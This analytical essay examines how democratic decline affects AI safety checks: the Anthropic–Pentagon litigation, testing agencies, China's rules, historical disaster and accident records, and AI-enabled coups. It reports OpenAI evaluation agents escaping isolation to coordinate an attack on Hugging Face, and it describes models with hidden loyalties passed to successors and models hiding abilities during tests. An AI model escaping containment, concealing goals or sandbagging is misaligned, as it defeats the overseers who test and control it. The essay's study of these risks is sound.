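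| Appeals | The government appealed the March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled | 13 October: Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found in August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version first. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining argument was that the Pentagon had lost trust in Anthropic, which Michael attributed largely to what the company had said to the press.

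She also ruled that Hegseth had no power to make contractors boycott Anthropic, and that the government should have heard the company's side first. The law required him to explain to congressional committees why milder measures would not do, but his letters to them described no milder measure he had considered. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026), Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right research group, approved of the outcome and criticised officials for making flimsy security allegations against businesses.

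About a week later Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The designation under the 2018 law was still in force because the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend it, so the post did not defy Lin's ruling. She had noted that the government had complied with her March injunction for more than five months.

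The D.C. Circuit then upheld that second designation. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not change the result, because the Pentagon will need new versions and the company shapes how each one behaves through training. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it had campaigned for AI regulation.

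Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that by "manipulate" Congress meant deceptive, hostile acts, because the word follows others such as "sabotage" in the statute. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary although the statute's own words point to a narrower meaning. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

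Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November. Samuel Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### Who should set the limits

The government's democratic argument is serious. Hegseth said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who misuses autonomous weapons but have no such power over Amodei. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials phone the company for permission when they needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander could hardly plan an operation that depended on such a call. According to Defense News'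 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas took seriously the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down and cause important operations to fail.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, puts the point more moderately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of vital technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

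These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but they don't justify a boycott that reached contractors' unrelated business. Lin said the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. The phrase "all lawful uses" also protects people only as well as the law does. If Congress has not updated surveillance law for AI, officials can lawfully use the gap, and in classified work the executive's own lawyers often decide alone what the law allows. The government's argument is strongest when Congress and the courts are also doing their jobs, because an elected president is only one part of a democracy.

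A contractor's refusal is a poor substitute for democratic institutions, because one company's limits do little if a competitor will supply the same service without them. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

The case gives mixed evidence of how well courts can check the government. Anthropic got an injunction 17 days after suing, from a judge who examined the government's security claims closely and found little support for them. But the Pentagon kept its label by relying on a second, broader law. Foreign conflict can also weaken the courts as a check, and it influenced the outcome here. In their April order, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in WFMD's copy of a Fox News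 story.

However, the judges don't look captured, and it is normal for judges to disagree about a statute. Trump appointed both members of the majority, but another Republican president appointed Henderson, who openly criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Nobody in the case tested whether Claude was aligned, and the lawsuit would have been the same either way. The two limits were contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The concession that Claude is no riskier than its competitors is only a comparison with other models that nobody fully understands.

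The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still affect how companies train military models. If shaping a model's behaviour can count as manipulating it, a company that trains its model to refuse certain orders may be creating a legal risk. Companies would then have a reason to leave out such refusals, including a refusal to help a president use troops against the legislature.

### Agencies and independent testers

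Expert testers can find dangers that judges and voters can't, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Testing requires access to the model, enough skilled staff and the freedom to report bad results. A leader can undermine it by dismissing the staff, changing their mission or making their jobs depend on pleasing him. The check has failed if testing stops, if only favourable results are published, or if bad results don't affect whether a model is released.

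On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The order had required developers to tell the government the results of safety tests on the most powerful models. Soon afterwards, the government began dismissing probationary staff. This especially reduced its AI expertise because the Biden administration had recruited more than 200 AI specialists in its last two years.

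The first director of the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's Commerce Department had set up to test frontier models, left in February 2025. In March, *Wired* reported that the institute's parent agency had removed references to "AI safety" from an agreement with outside researchers and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its focus to national-security risks and foreign models.

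The centre kept testing American models too. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the centre's staff had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. By combining them with another technique, an attacker could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The government could still find flaws and get them fixed, but only when a company chose to cooperate. The centre had no statute of its own at that point, so the commerce secretary could close it as well as rename it.

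New presidents are entitled to change an agency's priorities, and much of this was ordinary politics, but removing officials whom the law protects is different. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by companies, including AI companies. The statute allows a president to remove commissioners only for misconduct or neglect, and Trump accused them of neither. Agency leaders who can be fired over an unwelcome finding are less likely to publish one about a company the president favours.

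### California's suit against OpenAI

State officials are a harder check for the president to disable because they don't work for him. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent tester METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

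No judge has ruled on that allegation, but several checks worked in sequence: outsiders investigated, the public learned what they had found, and a state sued without needing federal permission. The suit came four months after the attack, which is quick for a lawsuit and slow compared with AI development. A court can award damages for a break-in, but it could do little about an AI system that had permanently escaped human control. For dangers of that size, the suit is useful mainly as a warning, if it leads other developers to contain their agents better before an evaluation.

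### The press and whistleblowers

Journalists and employees can reveal what a company or government would rather hide, including a failed test, an accident or an order to skip a precaution. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they didn't promise never to criticise the company, or if they broke that promise. OpenAI dropped the requirement within days. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

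Press scrutiny is weakest in military AI, where leaking classified information is a crime. In October 2025 most major news organisations gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new rules on seeking information that officials had not authorised for release. Their reporters still covered the military, but could no longer approach officials in the building's corridors.

The Anthropic dispute also gives people inside AI companies a reason to be wary of speaking publicly. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for calling it a risk. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people working in AI argued that punishing a developer this way would discourage debate among those best able to spot catastrophic misuse. Outsiders would struggle to notice this silence, because a laboratory whose staff don't discuss its problems looks much like a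 safe one. As a rough test, if the first report of every accident comes from the company responsible or from a government that depends on it, outsiders have probably lost their sources.

### Healthy democracies also fail to regulate

Lobbying and gridlock can defeat AI regulation even in countries with free elections and independent courts. The US Congress passed no frontier AI law under Biden. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. It would have required safety plans and audits for the largest models. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched a US political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months after companies complained about them.

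This objection implies that democratic decline can do only limited harm through legislation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy democracy has a 20% chance of passing an adequate AI law in time, and a declining one has a 10% chance. Decline then lowers the chance by 10 percentage points, but even the healthy democracy would fail 80% of the time. Someone who wants better AI laws might achieve more by limiting corporate money in politics than by defending the courts.

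The same governments have sometimes corrected themselves, though. Newsom signed a narrower safety law a year after his veto. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and regulators can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. Democratic decline also threatens checks other than legislation. Gridlock in Congress didn't stop Anthropic from getting an injunction or METR from publishing its findings. A law on companies also does little to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power, because the group may be the government. Independent courts and a free press help guard against that danger, even in a country that regulates its companies badly.

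### China's binding rules

China, an autocracy, regulates AI more tightly in some respects than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to test for. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and their models must refuse at least 95% of the questions they should not answer under the standard. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. American federal regulators have no comparable general power to keep a chatbot off the market.

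Much of China's AI regulation is about political control. The first risks it lists include inciting people to subvert state power and undermining national unity. Others, such as discrimination and infringement of privacy, also concern European regulators. The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so a laboratory could train a far more powerful model for its own use without being subject to them. Chinese authorities do discuss loss of human control, notably in a safety framework published in September 2025, but it is voluntary.

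Chinese citizens can hold companies to some rules. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor after companies used AI to copy her voice without consent. Citizens have much less power over the regulator. The Cyberspace Administration is an office of the Communist Party as well as of the state, the courts answer to the Party, and censors can remove reporting that embarrasses it. If officials exempted a favoured company or a military project, no opposition legislator could hold a hearing and no newspaper could safely investigate. Beijing could probably stop a Chinese company's training run faster than Washington could stop an American one, if China's leaders wanted to. But if they wanted the run to continue, an engineer who thought it was dangerous would have nobody outside the Party to tell.

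## How democracies and autocracies have handled other dangers

Nobody can yet systematically compare how democracies and autocracies handle advanced AI, because nearly all frontier AI comes from two countries and no AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that worries people. Researchers have much better data on famines, earthquakes, epidemics, accidents and wars. Most of their studies compare democracies with other countries, rather than one democracy before and after it declines.

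### Famines and natural disasters

In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) made the best-known claim in this field, that no independent democracy with a reasonably free press has ever had a major famine. Nearly 30 million people died in China's famine of 1958 to 1961, and the government kept the policies behind it for three years because no opposition party or newspaper could object. India's last famine under British rule came in 1943, and Sen says famines disappeared after independence. He thinks famines are easy to prevent, for instance by giving paid work to people who can't afford food, and that a government facing elections and critics has to make the effort.

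Poor democracies have had food crises that some scholars count as famines, including those in Bihar, India, in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), Alex de Waal compared such cases with countries' freedom of expression, scored from 0 to 1. Among the countries he compared, every famine at a score of 0.5 or above killed fewer than 100,000 people, except one in southern Sudan in 1988. He suggests that some of the governments lacked the means to act and others cared little about the starving minorities.

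*Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa*, a World Peace Foundation paper by graduate student Raffael Hueberli, counts 22 famines and severe food crises in Africa since independence. Autocracies had 21 of them, and an electoral democracy, Nigeria, had one. The paper doesn't say how many years African countries spent under each kind of government. If they were democracies only 5% of the time, we would expect about one of the 22 crises to happen in a democracy by chance. The true share is probably higher, so democracies probably did have fewer crises than chance would predict. Conflict may explain part of that difference, because 17 of the 22 crises happened during conflicts, which can lead to both hunger and dictatorship.

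Sen called famine the easiest case to analyse. Reporters can photograph starving people, officials know the remedy, and there are usually months in which to apply it. When an AI model hides its abilities during a test, reporters have nothing to photograph and nobody is sure of the remedy. Sen and Jean Drèze also calculated that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years than the Chinese famine caused. Indian newspapers and voters did much less about these deaths than about famine, because everyday malnutrition is rarely news. The danger from AI may also get little public attention until very late.

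The standard study of deaths from natural disasters is the economist Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), which compared annual deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also lost fewer people. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021), a review of the research, reached a similar conclusion about democracy and the quality of government.

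Wealth, democracy and competent officials tend to go together, so it is hard to tell which of them saves lives. Chile and Haiti both had huge earthquakes in 2010. Chile's was far stronger, yet Crikey gives estimates of 550 deaths there and 300,000 in Haiti. However, Chile was much richer, the Haitian earthquake struck close to the capital, and Chile had spent decades improving its building codes under both elected governments and a dictatorship.

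Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016), in *Gimme Shelter*, tried to separate the effects of democracy from those of government competence. They found that more democratic countries had fewer people affected by disasters only where institutions were good. Where institutions were poor, disasters seemed to affect more people in democracies than in autocracies. Elections may create a demand for protection, but capable institutions are still needed to provide it. If the same holds for AI, a government that keeps its elections but dismisses its AI specialists could lose most of democracy's benefit for safety.

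### Honest numbers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, autocracies appeared to be doing much better than democracies. *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) compared official death counts up to September 2021. The 91 more democratic countries reported an average of 116 deaths per 100,000 people, and the 81 more autocratic ones reported 39.

They then looked at excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number predicted from past trends. A government can choose not to attribute a death to COVID-19, but hiding the death itself is harder. On this measure, autocracies no longer had an advantage, and democracies had slightly fewer deaths. As with natural disasters, democracy made the clearest difference where the state was competent.

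The excess-death figures are partly estimates, because many countries don't publish reliable totals. *The Economist*, which compiled the data, filled the gaps with a statistical model that included democracy scores among its 121 inputs, so a link between democracy and deaths could come partly from the model itself. Knutsen and Kolvani warn about this, though they don't know which way it would bias the result.

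Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, avoided most of this problem by focusing on 93 countries that had reported total deaths. After adjusting for age, income, infections, vaccination, lockdowns and government effectiveness, they found that the most autocratic countries left out 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people each month than the most democratic ones, or about 6,350 more a month in a country of 50 million. The evidence that autocracies also had more excess deaths was weaker, and the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers added 65 countries with modelled totals.

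A country with few tests will miss many COVID-19 deaths, so a gap between its official toll and its excess deaths doesn't prove that anyone lied. The gap in Belarus is harder to excuse. The country never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before 18 August 2021, and hacked government data later suggested that excess deaths were about 14 times the official toll.

Autocracies also seem to overstate their economic growth. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared official growth figures with satellite records of light at night, which usually increases as an economy grows. The same increase in light came with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%.

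Night lights are a rough guide to output because some industries add to GDP without adding much light, and autocracies might have more of these industries. But an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), found that economic structure and electrification could not explain the difference. The difference was also larger in years of low growth and before elections, when a government has more reason to exaggerate. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that the inflated figures were concentrated in public investment and government spending. Autocracies did not inflate their trade figures, because the countries they trade with publish figures too.

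This is probably the most useful finding here for an AI agreement. A government inclined to lie will do so where nobody can check, so verification should rest on things that outsiders can count, such as chip sales and the power a data centre uses. The results of a laboratory's internal safety tests, like figures for public investment, are harder for outsiders to check. In the United States, though, private companies produce these results, and they have their own reasons to exaggerate. Democracies got more honest death counts partly because health agencies had some independence from the politicians they might embarrass. AI companies reporting their own test results have no such independence unless a law creates it.

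### Accidents under pressure

During the Cold War, both superpowers hurried to develop dangerous technology, so their accidents are a closer precedent for an AI race than earthquakes are. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, blame great-power competition for carelessness in the Soviet biological weapons programme and the American nuclear programme. The best-known accidents give some idea of what haste, secrecy and type of government each contributed to them.

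| Accident | What happened | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, US, 1954 | A hydrogen bomb exploded with 2.5 times the expected force and showered islanders and a Japanese fishing boat with fallout | About two weeks later |
| Nedelin disaster, USSR, 1960 | A missile ignited on the launch pad while crews worked on it | 1989 |
| Goldsboro, US, 1961 | A bomber broke up in flight and dropped two hydrogen bombs on North Carolina | The crash at once; official confirmation of how nearly one bomb exploded in 2013 |
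| Sverdlovsk, USSR, 1979 | Anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory and killed at least 66 people | The outbreak within a year; official confirmation of the cause in 1992 |
| Challenger, US, January 1986 | Seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather and seven astronauts died | At once; the cause within five months |
| Chernobyl, USSR, April 1986 | A nuclear reactor exploded during a safety test | Two days later; a full account of the design flaws by 1992 |

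The Nedelin disaster is the clearest example of haste under rivalry. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted to launch a new intercontinental missile before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November. When it developed faults, crews repaired it with its tanks full, because draining them would have caused a long delay. Nedelin sat close to the rocket to hurry them along. It exploded, killing him and dozens of others, perhaps more than a hundred.

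The United States also took risks because of its rival. The bomber that crashed near Goldsboro was flying with live weapons because the Air Force feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy its planes on the ground. A government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. American commanders went ahead with the Castle Bravo nuclear test at Bikini Atoll in 1954 even though the wind had become less favourable.

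Rivalry explains less about the Challenger and Chernobyl accidents of 1986, and organisations can evidently become reckless without a foreign enemy. NASA was trying to keep to an ambitious flight schedule, and managers overruled engineers who had advised against launching Challenger in the cold. Chernobyl was a civilian power station.

Two American cases show how much secrecy matters under the same type of government. After Challenger exploded on live television, a presidential commission questioned engineers in public, and NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. Nuclear weapons received far less scrutiny. The Pentagon publicly listed 32 serious accidents from 1950 to 1980, but the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained records of at least 700 significant accidents and incidents from 1950 to 1968 alone. He describes them in *Command and Control* (2013), along with weapons engineers' long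 struggle to get safer designs adopted.

The type of government affected how long the secrecy lasted and how far it spread. Soviet officials announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash. After Sverdlovsk they blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. A Soviet journalist in 1979 could not freely interview the victims or use a freedom of information law to get records. The US Atomic Energy Commission also played down the fallout from Castle Bravo, but Japanese reporters talked to the sick fishermen when their boat came home, and Schlosser got his records through a freedom of information law.

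Soviet secrecy kept safety information even from the operators of the Chernobyl reactor. Soviet specialists had learned from tests at another plant in 1983 that inserting the control rods, which are supposed to shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power, but Chernobyl's operators were not properly warned. A similar failure had already happened in the United States, an open society. In 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the reactor partially melted down. The same kind of valve had stuck open earlier at a plant in Ohio, but an engineer's warning about it never reached Three Mile Island's operators.

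The type of government seems to affect learning after an accident more than the chance of having one. A few famous cases can't establish accident rates, especially since American archives are more open and show more near misses. The lessons also don't always last. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after again getting used to a known defect.

An accident at an AI laboratory today would probably be easier to hide than the loss of Challenger, because few outsiders would see it and the company would treat the details as trade secrets. If the government took over the laboratories to beat China, military secrecy would replace trade secrecy, and even an American project could come to resemble the nuclear weapons programme of 1961. There may also be less time to learn. NASA stopped flying shuttles for 32 months after Challenger and then tried again, but people might get no second attempt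 after losing control of a superintelligence.

### War and international agreements

Established democracies rarely or never go to war with each other, depending on how strictly one defines democracy. This pattern is known as the democratic peace. Existential Crunch's *Democratic Resilience* cites a 2017 review by the political scientist Dan Reiter, who concluded that the pattern holds after accounting for economic and other explanations. Sceptics point out that there were few democracies before 1945 and that most democracies after that were allies against the Soviet Union.

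The democratic peace, the tendency of democracies not to fight each other, doesn't protect the United States and China from war, because China isn't a democracy. American democratic decline therefore can't remove that protection. It might do more damage to relations with Europe, Japan and South Korea, whose cooperation Washington needs to control the supply of advanced chips.

Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested one explanation for the democratic peace in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013). They told people in Britain and the United States about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons and asked whether they would support a military strike to stop it. They randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, whether it was an ally, and whether its military was strong or weak. Calling it a democracy reduced support for a strike by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points.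 *Existential Crunch* gives the effect as 20% to 40%, which is the drop relative to support for striking a non-democracy. People saw a democracy as less threatening and thought attacking one was more immoral.

The scenario is close to a strike on a rival's AI project, so the experiment is unusually relevant. But it measured what people said about an imaginary country, and a president might order a cyberattack without consulting anyone. The imaginary democracy also showed every sign of remaining one, so the results don't show how people would treat a democracy in decline.

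Autocracies also differ from one another in how often they start military disputes. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Weeks sorted them by whether the leader was a civilian or a military officer and whether other powerful people could remove him. Civilian regimes with a strong ruling party started disputes about as rarely as democracies did, while personal dictators and military juntas started more. A party elite can punish a leader for a foolish war, much as voters can. A dictator who controls the security services and appoints his own advisers has less to fear from defeat and hears less bad news.

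Weeks's result is relevant to both AI powers. China's leadership after Mao was closer to her restrained, party-led type, but Xi Jinping abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and has gathered far more power than his recent predecessors. If this has made China a more personal dictatorship, the risk of conflict may have risen even though China is no less democratic than before. In the United States, executive aggrandizement would also free a leader from people who could punish him. Still, Weeks studied disputes mostly during the Cold War, and few of the personal dictators in her data faced a rival that could destroy their country.

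Democracies also sign more trade agreements. In *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (2002), Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff studied pairs of countries from 1951 to 1992. Two democracies were about twice as likely to form a trade agreement as a democracy and an autocracy, and about four times as likely as two autocracies. Their explanation is that voters can't easily tell whether a bad economy is the government's fault. An agreement helps an honest leader because the trading partner will complain if the leader breaks it, so voters are reassured when they hear no complaint.

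This mechanism would be weaker for AI, because a forbidden training run may go unnoticed outside the laboratory, whereas importers notice a new tariff immediately. Trade partners also don't usually fear conquest, the fear that makes the commitment problem so severe between Washington and Beijing. The Cold War treaties show that a democracy and an autocracy can agree to limit weapons, and stable elections don't guarantee that a democracy will stay in a treaty. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002.

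### Democracies in decline

The studies of famine, natural disasters, growth figures, war and trade mostly describe differences between countries, so they are not forecasts for a country that is changing. Suppose a stable democracy scores 0.8 on an index of democracy and an autocracy scores 0.2. A democracy that falls to 0.5 is halfway between them on the index, but it may still have the trained officials and careful habits it had before. Or it may handle dangers worse than either if its leaders are fighting the courts and civil service, since in a settled autocracy it is at least clear who is in charge.

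There is some evidence that countries between autocracy and democracy are unusually prone to war. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued in 1995 that countries moving towards democracy with weak institutions were more likely to fight wars, partly because insecure politicians stirred up nationalism to win support. Later researchers have disputed how general this pattern is. It also may not apply to declining democracies, which are moving in the opposite direction and may have long-established institutions that new democracies lack.

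Evidence on official data is more directly relevant, because it identifies specific checks on manipulation. *Regime type and data manipulation* warns researchers against relying on official COVID-19 figures where opposition parties lack autonomy or elections are uncompetitive, which can happen well before a country abolishes elections. A Cato Institute research brief compared Russian regions and found that the extent to which officials manipulated death figures depended on the strength of civil society and regional institutions. All these regions had the same president, so local checks seem to matter even under an autocratic national government.

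India, Sen's main example of a democracy that protects its people, had also become less democratic by the time of the pandemic, according to several indices. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that the country had 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about ten times the official COVID-19 toll. The Indian government rejected the estimate. Poor registration of deaths accounts for some of the gap, so democratic decline doesn't explain all of it, but holding a free election in 2019 did not ensure that deaths were counted honestly in 2021.

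The United States had a smaller test in August 2025, when Donald Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. He claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. The bureau kept publishing bad news, which suggests that its staff and procedures could withstand losing a director. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had much less time to build up comparable staff and procedures.

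Democratic declines often reverse. *Existential Crunch* cites a 2025 study by Marina Nord and colleagues, which found that countries recovered in less than five years in 52% of the episodes of decline since 1900, and in 73% of those in the last 30 years. After a decline that short, a country can repair a statistics office or rejoin a trade agreement. But the first ChatGPT came out only four years ago, so even a short decline could cover the period in which developers build superintelligence.

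## How AI and foreign threats can concentrate power

A democracy in decline can often recover because its leader still needs other people's cooperation, as even autocrats do. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow and confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems that obeyed every order had driven the tanks, the plotters would have had far fewer people to persuade.

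Those systems could be perfectly aligned, and their reliability would make them more useful to the plotters.

### Three ways AI could help a coup

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI replaces the human cooperation that a coup would otherwise need. The fullest account is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and identify three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

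AI systems could become openly loyal to one leader without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a military facing a hostile rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which takes priority, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that current US law might allow robots that simply follow the president's instructions.

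Replacing people with AI also makes a coup easier to hide. If a coup needs 500 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is below 1%. If AI does the work of all but five of them, that chance rises to 95%.

AI with hidden loyalties would look like an ordinary product but secretly serve someone else, most likely the head of the company that built it. AI might eventually do the company's research, and the head could then order it to train the next model to be secretly loyal to him. Each model could pass this loyalty to its successor, including one sold to an army. Auditors might catch this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded.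 The fourth team could only send the model questions and failed. An army that buys a finished model may have no more access than that team did.

Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn that companies might never release some of their strongest systems, and that a small group could then build power without outsiders noticing. They reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. Most used "deploy" loosely enough that regulators could argue it covers internal use.

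A group with much stronger AI than everyone else could hack the army's robots or secretly build military robots of its own. It would not need to control the whole army. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, political scientist Naunihal Singh's study of coups, which argues that soldiers mostly side with whoever they expect to win. So a coup may succeed if a tenth of the forces act and the rest hesitate.

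Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the argument rests on hypothetical scenarios. The danger from hidden loyalties and exclusive access depends heavily on whether one project gets far ahead. When several companies have models of similar strength, each can help check the others' systems, and a government can buy from more than one. Competition between companies leaves less time for safety work, but it offers some protection against this danger.

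### Where democratic decline makes it easier

Democratic decline probably matters most when a government decides whose orders its AI systems will obey. A legislature can refuse to fund robot soldiers unless they are designed to put the law above any commander. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first. Officials resign and the press protests, but judges under pressure from him let the plan go ahead. More independent judges might have stopped it then, but even they would struggle once the systems were in place, because courts rely on officials to carry out their rulings and the president would have replaced those officials with AI.

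A leader who has weakened the checks on his power also has more reason to go further, since he may face prosecution if he loses an election. AI would help him do so by ordinary means. Davidson told AXRP that leaders who centralise power usually need a justification their supporters will accept, whereas AI systems would follow instructions far more readily. Governments also have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. US tax officials, for example, audit fewer than one in a hundred individual returns. With cheap AI, they could examine every return, or only those of the president's critics.

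Democratic decline has less effect on the risk of hidden loyalties, because a dishonest chief executive could deceive a healthy government too. But a government that had dismissed its expert testers would be easier to deceive.

### When leaders no longer need citizens

AI could also set off democratic decline in a healthy country. Rulers have often given ordinary people rights because they needed soldiers, taxes and educated workers, according to *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars, when governments were asking citizens to fight and pay. An army of drones needs fewer recruits, and an automated economy may need fewer educated workers. Von Knebel thinks the need for taxes might still give citizens some protection.

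*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives reasons to doubt even that. If AI takes people's jobs, governments lose income tax just as more people need benefits. They would have to raise more from AI companies, which would gain a say in how it is spent. The change could be large, because individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of US federal revenue in fiscal year 2024, while corporate income tax supplied about a tenth. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil become less accountable to their citizens.

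In Carvalho's worst case, people who owned enough robots would hardly need anyone else, unlike medieval lords, who needed peasants to grow their food. The robot owners would have no material reason to support public schools, hospitals or a basic income. He presents this as an extreme outcome, not a forecast.

These arguments better explain why rulers might want to withdraw rights than how they would succeed in doing so. Most retired people neither work nor fight, but they have a lot of influence in democracies because they vote. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remains one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic.

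AI wealth may therefore be much less dangerous where courts and elections already work. Von Knebel cites a related finding by Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021) that economic development makes democratic decline less likely to start but gives no protection once the decline has begun.

AI could also strengthen democratic institutions. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had a language model write statements that people in Britain with different political views could all support. Participants preferred these to human mediators' statements 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) found that talking to a chatbot weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Propagandists could use chatbots to persuade people in the same way.

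Legislators and local reporters could use AI to search thousands of pages of contracts they have no time to read. Robot soldiers that put the law first might refuse an illegal order more reliably than frightened conscripts. Forethought also suggests that AI systems could alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup.

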